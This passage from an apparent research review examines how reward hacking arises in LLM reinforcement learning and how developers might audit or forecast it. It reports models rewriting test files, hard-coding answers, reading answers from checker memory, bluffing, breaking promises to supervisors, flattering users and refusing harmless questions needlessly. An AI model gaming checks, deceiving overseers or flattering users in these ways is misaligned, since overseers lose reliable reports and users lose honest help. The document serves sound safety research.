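An auditor would have no reason to object to a single reply that begins with "Okay". The fault is the repetition across replies, which doesn't exist until training creates it. An auditor could still look for such patterns by comparing the most common words in best-of-N winners with those in ordinary samples. Baldo and colleagues did not report such a test, or say how many of the 20 penalties their method would have produced from the starting model's replies alone.

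### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

A developer can use a list of exploits, with examples of each, to repair a reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They built new preference pairs in which the preferred response triggered no penalties and had a reward in the top quarter, while the other response, to the same prompt, triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs, about 15,000 in all, to the original 30,000 and then fitted a new reward model.

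Much as before, training against the new reward model made the benchmark score rise and then fall while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

If that is right, static audits are less useful, because new preference pairs are the obvious remedy for a bias found before RL. But the experiment doesn't show that retraining removed the original biases. The only measurement reported for the new reward model before RL is its accuracy on the test set, which rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. We can learn little about 20 particular habits from an overall accuracy score. Comparing the reward gap for each habit before and after retraining would have shown whether the retraining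 worked.

It may have worked only in part. The preferred responses already had high rewards, so the original reward model probably ranked many of the new pairs correctly and had little to learn from them. The two lists of penalties also overlap. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both, and about five more of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, including two for restating the client's words before asking a question.

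Some of the later exploits do look new. One penalty is for replies such as "Night." or "Talk soon." that end a conversation without warmth. Most of the original penalties were for saying too much, and a very short reply triggers none of them. The retraining may therefore have pushed the reward model too far toward brevity, much as the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment removed useful hedging along with padding. If so, scoring some curt replies with the new reward model before the second run would have revealed the problem.

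The lists would probably have differed somewhat even without retraining. In another experiment, Baldo and colleagues kept the original reward model but had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient in each conversation. The policy hacked the reward again, and the penalties only partly matched those from the first run. The model that writes the penalties is told to look for hacking, so it may also describe different flaws from one run to the next.

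The retraining experiment is good evidence that one round of repairs may not be enough, and that developers can't use test accuracy to judge whether the repairs worked. Because it covers one task and one proprietary reward model, it is weaker evidence that RL will always find exploits that no earlier check could have found.

### A fault in the fine-tuning data

Before RL, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. If some of those solutions cheat, the model may learn to cheat too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after this fine-tuning.

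In one experiment, the model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with a test that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that every answer passes. Because the original puzzle is easy to check, the researchers always know which responses cheated.

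OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of those were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The filter let the cheats through because it relied on the same flawed test.

Without fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, two of eight small models learned to cheat during RL, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the solutions and repeated the RL. Their cheating rates were close to zero at the start of RL, but several rose within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating in 96% of its responses, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated at all.

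When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the Qwen model, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout RL. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

Checking the data would have prevented this problem. A random sample of 250 solutions would have had about a 95% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a program that compared the files before and after could have found all of them. Sampling the fine-tuned policy would probably have been less informative, since it rarely cheated before RL.

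Clean data would not have prevented cheating in the two models that learned it during RL alone. The one analyzed, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, cheated in about 60% of its responses. It found its own way to cheat, changing the target number and never touching the test file, while the contaminated 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test. Still, anyone reviewing the set-up before RL could have seen that the policy had permission to edit the problem.

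The cheating also changed form on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem. Of its solutions that passed those tests, 3% cheated this way before fine-tuning and 38% did after RL. An auditor who searched the data only for edited test files would have found the source of the problem but might not have predicted this behavior.

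A comparison of two larger models also suggests that RL makes cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and to R1-Zero, a sibling trained with RL. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reviews this comparison, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but calls the evidence suggestive because it comes from a single model family. At DeepSeek-V3's rate, a sample of 500 responses would probably have contained a few exploits, but it wouldn't have shown how common they could become.

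### Incentives written into the reward

When people write the reward themselves, an auditor can sometimes work out what it encourages without sampling any responses. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward looked only at whether the model refused:

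| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |

Refusing is always the better choice on ambiguous questions. On the others, a policy that can't tell harmless from risky does better by refusing whenever the estimated chance of risk is above one in three. In the main training set, 234 of 649 questions were risky, or 36%. A policy that ignored the images and refused everything would therefore receive an average reward of about +0.12, while one that answered everything would receive −0.12. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word, which slightly increases the advantage of a short refusal.

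The researchers designed the reward to be exploitable, and after RL a judge classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, mostly unnecessary or generic refusals. The rate was 18.3% for the largest model, perhaps because it was better at telling the questions apart. A second reward, which also compared each response with a reference answer, lowered the rates to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

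To find out whether RL had created these failures or the starting model already had them, Yao and colleagues looked only at cases where the trained policy earned a higher reward than the starting model had on the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common in these cases than overall, and they conclude that RL actively creates failures.

The measure doesn't establish this, because it ignores whether the starting model's response was also a failure. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless question in 60 words and the trained policy refuses it in 10. The trained policy scores half a point higher for brevity, so the measure counts a new failure, although both models refused. The starting model's hacking rate would settle the question, but the researchers don't report it.

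Better evidence that RL made the responses worse comes from a judge that compared responses to the same question. With the simplest reward, the judge rated the smallest trained model about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the starting model. Even for the largest model, 54.9% of responses got worse. An auditor who had seen the table of rewards would have expected this kind of damage.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

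Rubrics can also be inspected, but a policy can exploit them in two ways. The judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judges' decisions.

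A test on the base policy's responses had already shown that GPT-4o-mini was the riskier judge. It wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its decisions on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

During RL, the researchers measured the share of criteria on which the whole panel disagreed with the judge, among those for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The early test therefore identified the safer judge, but it couldn't show that the weaker judge's mistakes would make up a growing share of the policy's gains.

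The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training. The judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or said something only loosely related. Each kind accounted for about a third of the 53,447 mistakes, with similar shares for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. RL seems to have led the judges to make more of the same kinds of mistakes. Such broad categories could hide new exploits, though, and each setting had only one run.

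The better judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. When the same three models compared the responses without a rubric, they chose the base policy's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

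An auditor could have suspected this from the rubrics alone. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight in the analyzed rubrics, while criteria that check whether claims are true, or that something unwanted is absent, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. These figures don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria for specific errors to test whether it did.

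### Known biases that take hold late or never

Even if an audit finds every bias in a reward signal, the developer still has to know which ones RL will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by planting biases in a judge. In each run, the judge gave an extra half point for one feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two datasets, for eight runs in total.

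The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, although the bonus was the same size in every run. It never began in the other two runs, possibly because the rewarded feature was too rare in the kind of response they produced.

Hacking began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had started, by dividing the odds of the feature in successful responses by its odds in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following dataset, the ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. The order also matched on the other dataset, which held health questions, though six runs are too few to establish a precise rule.

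This fits the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which a behavior spreads according to how it covaries with the total reward. The bonus and the reward for quality both reinforce a feature that usually accompanies good answers, but if the feature usually accompanies bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the effect of the quality reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates the extreme case, in which a trait earns no reward itself and is only associated with the quality that does.

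A bias found before RL is therefore more worrying if the feature it favors is already fairly common in the base policy's responses and tends to appear in the good ones. Seeing no hacking early in a run is weak evidence of safety. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies randomly removing rubric criteria during training, also reports that hacking sets in late.

### Policies that follow the grader

The exploits described so far have been specific habits, such as refusing questions or editing a file. A policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, where the grader is any process that scores the policy's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking and tries to measure how it changes during RL.

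Whether a policy follows the grader or its developers is hard to measure, because its behavior is the same either way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore separated the two by fine-tuning one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader rewarding one style of code and users preferring another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the grader has more influence on the model than the users do.

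They applied this to four checkpoints from an RL run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from early to late checkpoints, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

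The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With those preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

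A policy like this mostly doesn't make a fixed list of reward-model probes go out of date, because the reward gap on a given set of responses changes only if the reward model does. But the list of behaviors worth measuring may become incomplete, because a reward-seeking policy can pick up a new exploit from any clue about how the grader works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of text suggests that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4, which nobody would have thought to put on a list of behaviors to measure.

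Probes of the policy itself are more vulnerable because a policy that recognizes a test may give the answer it expects the test to reward. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models doing this. The same honesty test could produce a good or bad score depending on what the policy believes about the grader. Their method is less vulnerable because it doesn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, but they are unsure whether it will keep working on more capable models that might notice the implanted beliefs.

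The evidence for this concern is indirect. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a fixed set of probes becomes less accurate during training, and the upward trend they report comes from a single RL run on mostly short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on some tests than on others. Their earliest checkpoint had already been through some RL, so the results can't show how much reward-seeking there was before RL began.

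## Forecasting exploits from small runs and early checkpoints

Besides auditing before any RL or waiting for the full run, a developer can run a little RL, or simulate it, and forecast which exploits will emerge later. Such a forecast can account for how the policy changes during training, which a static audit can't. The best-developed methods come from coding tasks, where a program can often detect whether a response cheated.

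### Simulating a run before starting it

Deng and colleagues, at Google Research, built their simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's responses hack. The best-of-N test described earlier predicts only whether a behavior will become more common, not when.

In one of the two sets of programming problems, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show it, so the policy can write its own version that accepts anything. In the other, a solution earns full reward if it passes the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy can hard-code those answers.

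SimHack doesn't model the billions of parameters inside the policy. For each prompt it tracks only the shares of responses that are correct, that hack, and that do neither. A simulation works as follows:

1. The researchers sample the base policy many times on every prompt (1,024 times for the run_tests() problems) to estimate the starting shares.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the planned run would use and draws imaginary responses from their current shares, for example 16 per prompt.
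3. It updates the shares. Kinds of response that earned more than the average for their prompt become more common, both on that prompt and on others.
4. It repeats this until the end of the planned run and notes the onset. A hundred such simulations give a range of likely onsets.

Suppose 20% of the responses to a prompt are correct, 5% hack and 75% do neither. If an update multiplies the odds of a hack relative to "neither" by 2.7, and the odds of a correct answer relative to "neither" by 1.6, the new shares are about 27%, 11% and 62%. The researchers estimate the size of these updates from a few real runs, including how much a hack on one prompt increases hacking on another.

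They fitted and tested the simulator on their 325 RL runs, which cover 33 recipes. A recipe is a combination of starting model, prompt order, learning rate, number of responses per prompt and similar settings. In the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter one. They had ten real runs of each of those recipes, so they could also check how well five real runs predict the other five:

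| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can beat real runs because the onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. This makes the median of five real runs noisy, while simulated runs take little enough compute to repeat a hundred times. The last row concerns the step by which hacking has taken over in one run out of five. A developer who plans a single run and wants to stop in time probably cares more about this step than about the median, but SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting it. One of the eight recipes also had zero error for both methods, probably because hacking never took over before the run ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are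 12.9% and 26.9%.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours and one run of the larger model took 49, so the method saves training compute only if a developer wants to compare at least three recipes. Estimating the starting shares also required generating about a million responses, roughly 17 times the number generated in an average run in the dataset, though without the training updates.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose between prompt orders. They designed several by hand, picked the four with the best forecasts and trained real models on them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ordinary orders included one that put the most hack-prone prompts first, so the gain over the best of them is smaller than the average gain. The delay also helps only if the developer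 stops training before hacking becomes dominant.

### The starting rate doesn't settle the outcome

Deng and colleagues found that how often the base policy hacks does not reliably predict how soon hacking will take over during training. Some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach that point, and the same policy reached it at very different times under different training recipes. Hacking took over sooner when the policy wrote more responses per prompt, presumably because it had more chances to find the loophole. It also took over early when training began with easy problems. The researchers suggest that the hard problems left for later produced too few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

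Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word, using a different word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before RL | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
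| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The two results are compatible, because only the word changed between these runs. In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the rewarded word ("silver") the same and changed how the policy earned the rest of its reward. When the policy had to follow every writing instruction to earn anything, which it almost never managed, half of its responses contained "silver" by step 38. With slightly easier instructions and partial credit, it took 77 steps to reach the same share. The base rate is therefore useful for comparing exploits within one recipe, but not across recipes.

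The evidence doesn't establish Prime Intellect's further conclusion that no exploit is too rare for RL to find. At the starting rate of 0.16%, or about 1 in 640, about 20 of the run's 12,800 stories would have contained "Tuesday" even if the policy had learned nothing. An exploit that appears once in a million responses would probably not have appeared at all in a run of that size.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain more exactly how two runs with the same starting point can end differently. They study rewards that let a model choose between a bluff, which always pays a little, and an honest attempt, which pays more but only if it succeeds. For example, a model may call a buggy program correct, or it may report the bug and give an input that triggers it. If the bluff pays b, a successful attempt pays r, and attempts succeed with probability p, honesty pays better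 on average when

p × r / b > 1

The researchers measured p before RL and tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles, code and school math. No run that started above 1 ended in bluffing, so in these settings a measurement above 1 before RL could reliably rule it out.

When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the policy could improve. In one set of logic puzzles, honest attempts succeeded 77% of the time, and the researchers set the ratio to 0.95, so honesty would become the better choice once the success rate passed 81%. When a checker rewarded only valid attempts, the policy got better at them, and all four runs recovered from an early decline to end 68–85% honest. The researchers also tried rewarding attempts at random, with the same 77% probability. All four of these runs ended in bluffing because better attempts earned no extra reward, even though an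 auditor would have measured the same initial reward gap between honest attempts and bluffs as in the runs with the checker.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Its researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on coding solutions that exploit flawed checkers. At a series of checkpoints, they estimated how likely the model was to use types of exploit it had not seen in training.

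They used importance sampling, a way of estimating the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for the interference. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, called the donor, on examples of the exploits they wanted to measure. The donor then wrote out its reasoning for each problem. The researchers gave the first few words of that reasoning to the model under study, let it finish the response, and checked whether it cheated. Each exploit counted in proportion to

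probability that the studied model writes this opening / probability that the donor writes it

If the donor begins a response in a certain way 1 time in 10 and the studied model does so 1 time in 100,000, an exploit that follows this opening counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit. With enough samples, the average of these weighted counts equals the studied model's true exploit rate. To see how close they came, the researchers also sampled the model without the donor's help, 64 times per problem at the early checkpoints:

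| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

(The weights can push an estimate above 100%.)

The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The donor usually planned to cheat from the start of its reasoning, but of the 56 exploits found at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. In those cases, the model had been trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that fooled the checker. The donor rarely began its reasoning this way, so the estimates left out the most common route to an exploit. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words, and the estimates were much closer.

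The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line through the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The slope was steeper in all six cases where the rate passed 10% than in any of the ten where it didn't. The slope could be informative even though the estimates were low because the method tracks deliberate cheating. Fine-tuning on exploits made the reasoning behind deliberate cheating steadily more natural to the model, even while most of its exploits were still accidental.

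The perfect separation is weak evidence about RL. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to discover any exploits itself. Only two of the ten cases without hacking came from the exploit-trained model, which EleutherAI itself considers too few for a firm conclusion. The rest came from a comparison model trained on ordinary coding and math data, so the slopes may have reflected little more than which model had been trained to cheat.

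The results also show that exploits absent from a large early sample can become common later. For four of the exploit types, such as reading the expected answer out of the checker's memory, the researchers found no examples before checkpoint 25. They had drawn nearly 4,000 responses to the relevant problems at each earlier checkpoint they sampled, using prompts that contained hints about the exploits. By the last checkpoint, the model used these exploits in 44% of its responses. Importance sampling gave estimates above zero for these exploits from the start, but only because the researchers had already trained the donor on examples.

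### Asking the policy what a test would accept

A policy may have learned how to fool a test before it starts doing so. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call this ability PRIME and use it as a warning sign. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test program with three weaknesses. For example, a solution could return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against.

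At each checkpoint, the policy was shown a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed a complete set of tests. For each solution, it was asked whether the solution solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and what could let it pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

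The policy's answers improved first at judging correctness, at around step 27, then at predicting the test's verdict, at around step 47, and then at explaining the exploit, at around step 103. Hacking reached a steady 25% of responses at around step 164, about 40 steps after the PRIME score passed 0.35. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the 40-step gap may not hold in other runs.

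A better test is whether the score adds anything to watching the hacking rate itself. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints by both measures and looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| PRIME score now | Hacking now below 5% | Hacking now 5–15% | Hacking now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A policy with a high score but little hacking was soon hacking more than one with a low score that already hacked fairly often. This is good evidence that the score provides information beyond the current hacking rate. But nearby checkpoints in a run resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

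The PRIME score seems to measure whether a policy could exploit a flawed test. Whether it will do so also depends on the reward, so a high score doesn't always mean that hacking is coming. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed above 0.7. After they switched back to the flawed tests, the hacking rate rose back to 25% within 22 steps.

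### Exploits without a detector

Of these three methods, only SimHack makes its forecast before the planned run starts. The other two need checkpoints from training already under way, so a developer can use them to cut a run short but not to avoid starting it. All three depend on someone having identified the exploit.

In SimHack, a program labels every response in the reference runs. For the run_tests() loophole, it checks, among other things, whether the policy's own version of the function accepts a placeholder solution that always returns 0. If the policy found another way to exploit the reward, the program would label those responses "neither". Only correct answers and recognized hacks drive SimHack's updates, so it would not forecast the new exploit's spread, even if the exploit earned full reward in every reference run.

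EleutherAI's method needs examples of an exploit to train the donor, and a secure checker to recognize the exploit. PRIME needs a collection of cheating solutions and a complete set of tests. PRIME may be somewhat more general, because its questions don't mention any particular exploit. Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors on the policy's internal activations, and these worked fairly well on types of exploit left out of their training, but all of those exploits targeted the same kind of coding test.

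The need for a detector matters most for reward models fitted to human preferences. A developer could use a language model to label sycophantic responses and then forecast sycophancy much as SimHack forecasts hacking, although none of these studies tried this. But nobody could have labeled the "galactic" stories from the creative writing run described earlier until someone noticed the word.

### Reading the output of a trial run

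A small trial run can help find exploits that nobody has named in advance, if someone reads its output without a list of exploits to look for. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and tested whether a language-model agent could find the resulting hacks. The agent saw the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from a run, but was not told about the bias. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, and wrote small programs to test its guesses.

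The agent raised an alarm in all six runs with hacking, and its best version's estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. A single blessing in a health answer looks harmless, as does a single "Okay" in a counseling reply. The comparison covered only runs with a planted hack, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

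Reading a policy's outputs can also reveal habits that someone auditing the reward would have no reason to look for. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large Qwen model to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy and searched thousands of its games for changes in behavior. The policy had started sending duplicate messages, which an auditor could have predicted because the reward gave 0.02 points per message. It had also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, though these earned no points.

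The same project shows why such findings need testing. A language model that summarized the games proposed 14 changes in the policy's behavior, and experts rated them very helpful. But when Yan and colleagues gave these descriptions to other language models, only 3 of the 14 clearly improved the models' ability to tell early text from late text. Of 29 groups of features from a sparse autoencoder, 26 passed the test.

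Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during a production run, staff noticed the Mythos Preview model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A trial run might have revealed these behaviors early enough to avoid losing those three days.

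If a trial run reveals a habit, developers can handle it before the main run as they would any other flagged behavior. Baldo and colleagues add penalties during the main run, but the same kind of reading would work on a trial. Trials can be very cheap. Prime Intellect reports that one of its runs cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes.

A trial on a small model can miss an exploit, however, because the model may be unable to find it. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up hacking in 8% of its responses, a 7-billion-parameter model in 48% and a 14-billion-parameter model in 65%. SimHack's forecasts carried over from a small model to a larger one, but its loopholes were easy enough for the small model to use.

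A model's tendency to use exploits also depends on its family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters barely learned to hack during RL unless the prompt told them to. After fine-tuning on exploits, a larger Qwen model and a GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, the GPT-OSS model still used exploits about 25% of the time, and the Qwen model less than 5%. A trial should therefore start from the same base policy as the main run if the developer can afford it.

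The length of a trial is harder to choose, because a short trial can miss exploits that start late. Of the six planted hacks that Wang, Hao and colleagues observed, only two had begun by step 100, and two began after step 450. A short trial can also show an exploit that would fade with more training. Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs just above their threshold first moved toward bluffing, almost completely so on code, before honesty recovered.

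Training on fewer prompts may make exploits appear sooner. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training on a random 20% of the data produced the same pattern of reward hacking earlier. The policy also overfitted to the smaller set of prompts, so some behavior seen in such a trial may not occur in the full run.

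## Two OpenAI cases: the agreeable GPT-4o update and the goblins

Companies train their products on many reward signals at once and usually publish little about them. But OpenAI has described two cases in which training gave ChatGPT an unwanted habit. In April 2025, an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk but had no release test for it. From late 2025, its models mentioned goblins more and more often, a habit nobody had thought to look for.

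### An update that users liked in testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. After fine-tuning on good responses, it runs RL with signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Staff often test small changes to this process separately and then combine them. The April update to GPT-4o combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

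The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the combined model's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had liked it.

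OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them. A separate sycophancy test would have given OpenAI better evidence before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed one in 2022.

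OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

### What a probe for agreement might have shown

Auditors could have run a sycophancy probe like the one by Shapira and colleagues on the new feedback signal. OpenAI has not published such a probe, so we can only infer what one would have shown. The signal would probably have favored agreement on at least some prompts, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than others, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations.

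An audit would have needed prompts about plans, feelings and personal decisions as well as facts. In the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the two responses in a pair often validated the user equally, and raters' preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. An audit that tested only simple factual errors could therefore have found little. Many complaints about the April model concerned matters of judgment. For example, when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

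### When each signal looks safe by itself

Even a clear preference for agreement in the feedback signal wouldn't have shown what the whole reward favored. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals. The primary signal gives every agreeing response 0.2 points less than every correction, and the feedback signal adds 0.12 points for agreement. The developer is also considering cutting the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.4. If the base policy agrees with 20% of false beliefs, ideal training at β = 5 gives these results:

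| Reward | Total reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.20 | 8% |
| Feedback signal added | −0.08 | 14% |
| Primary signal's weight cut | −0.08 | 14% |
| Both changes | +0.04 | 23% |

Either change alone leaves agreement below its starting rate, but the two together raise it above that rate. A team that tests them separately could therefore approve both. The numbers are invented, but they show how OpenAI's diagnosis could be right even if every separate test was accurate.

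A static audit could catch this by scoring the same responses with the full weighted reward planned for the run. The GPT-4o case is therefore better evidence against auditing signals one at a time than against auditing before RL. But the update also changed memory and data, and an audit of the combined reward could miss the effects of those changes unless its prompts and base policy included them.

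The weights alone can also mislead an auditor. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO combines several rewards, it favors those whose scores vary most. A signal with a weight of 0.1 and a spread of 10 points can matter as much as one with a weight of 1 and a spread of 1 point. An auditor can account for this by scoring responses with the total reward.

Other effects of combining rewards are harder to see before training. According to *GDPO* (2026), when one objective is much easier than the others, a policy often concentrates on it regardless of how the rewards are weighted. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that changing the weights affected when a secondary reward took over, but not the outcome of training. If user approval is easier to improve than accuracy, giving approval a small weight may only delay the point at which it takes over. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights or said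 how it combines its signals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened with GPT-4o.

### A similar reward at Meta

Meta has published an experiment on the effects of giving user feedback different weights in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to the heart reactions that users left on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

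| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

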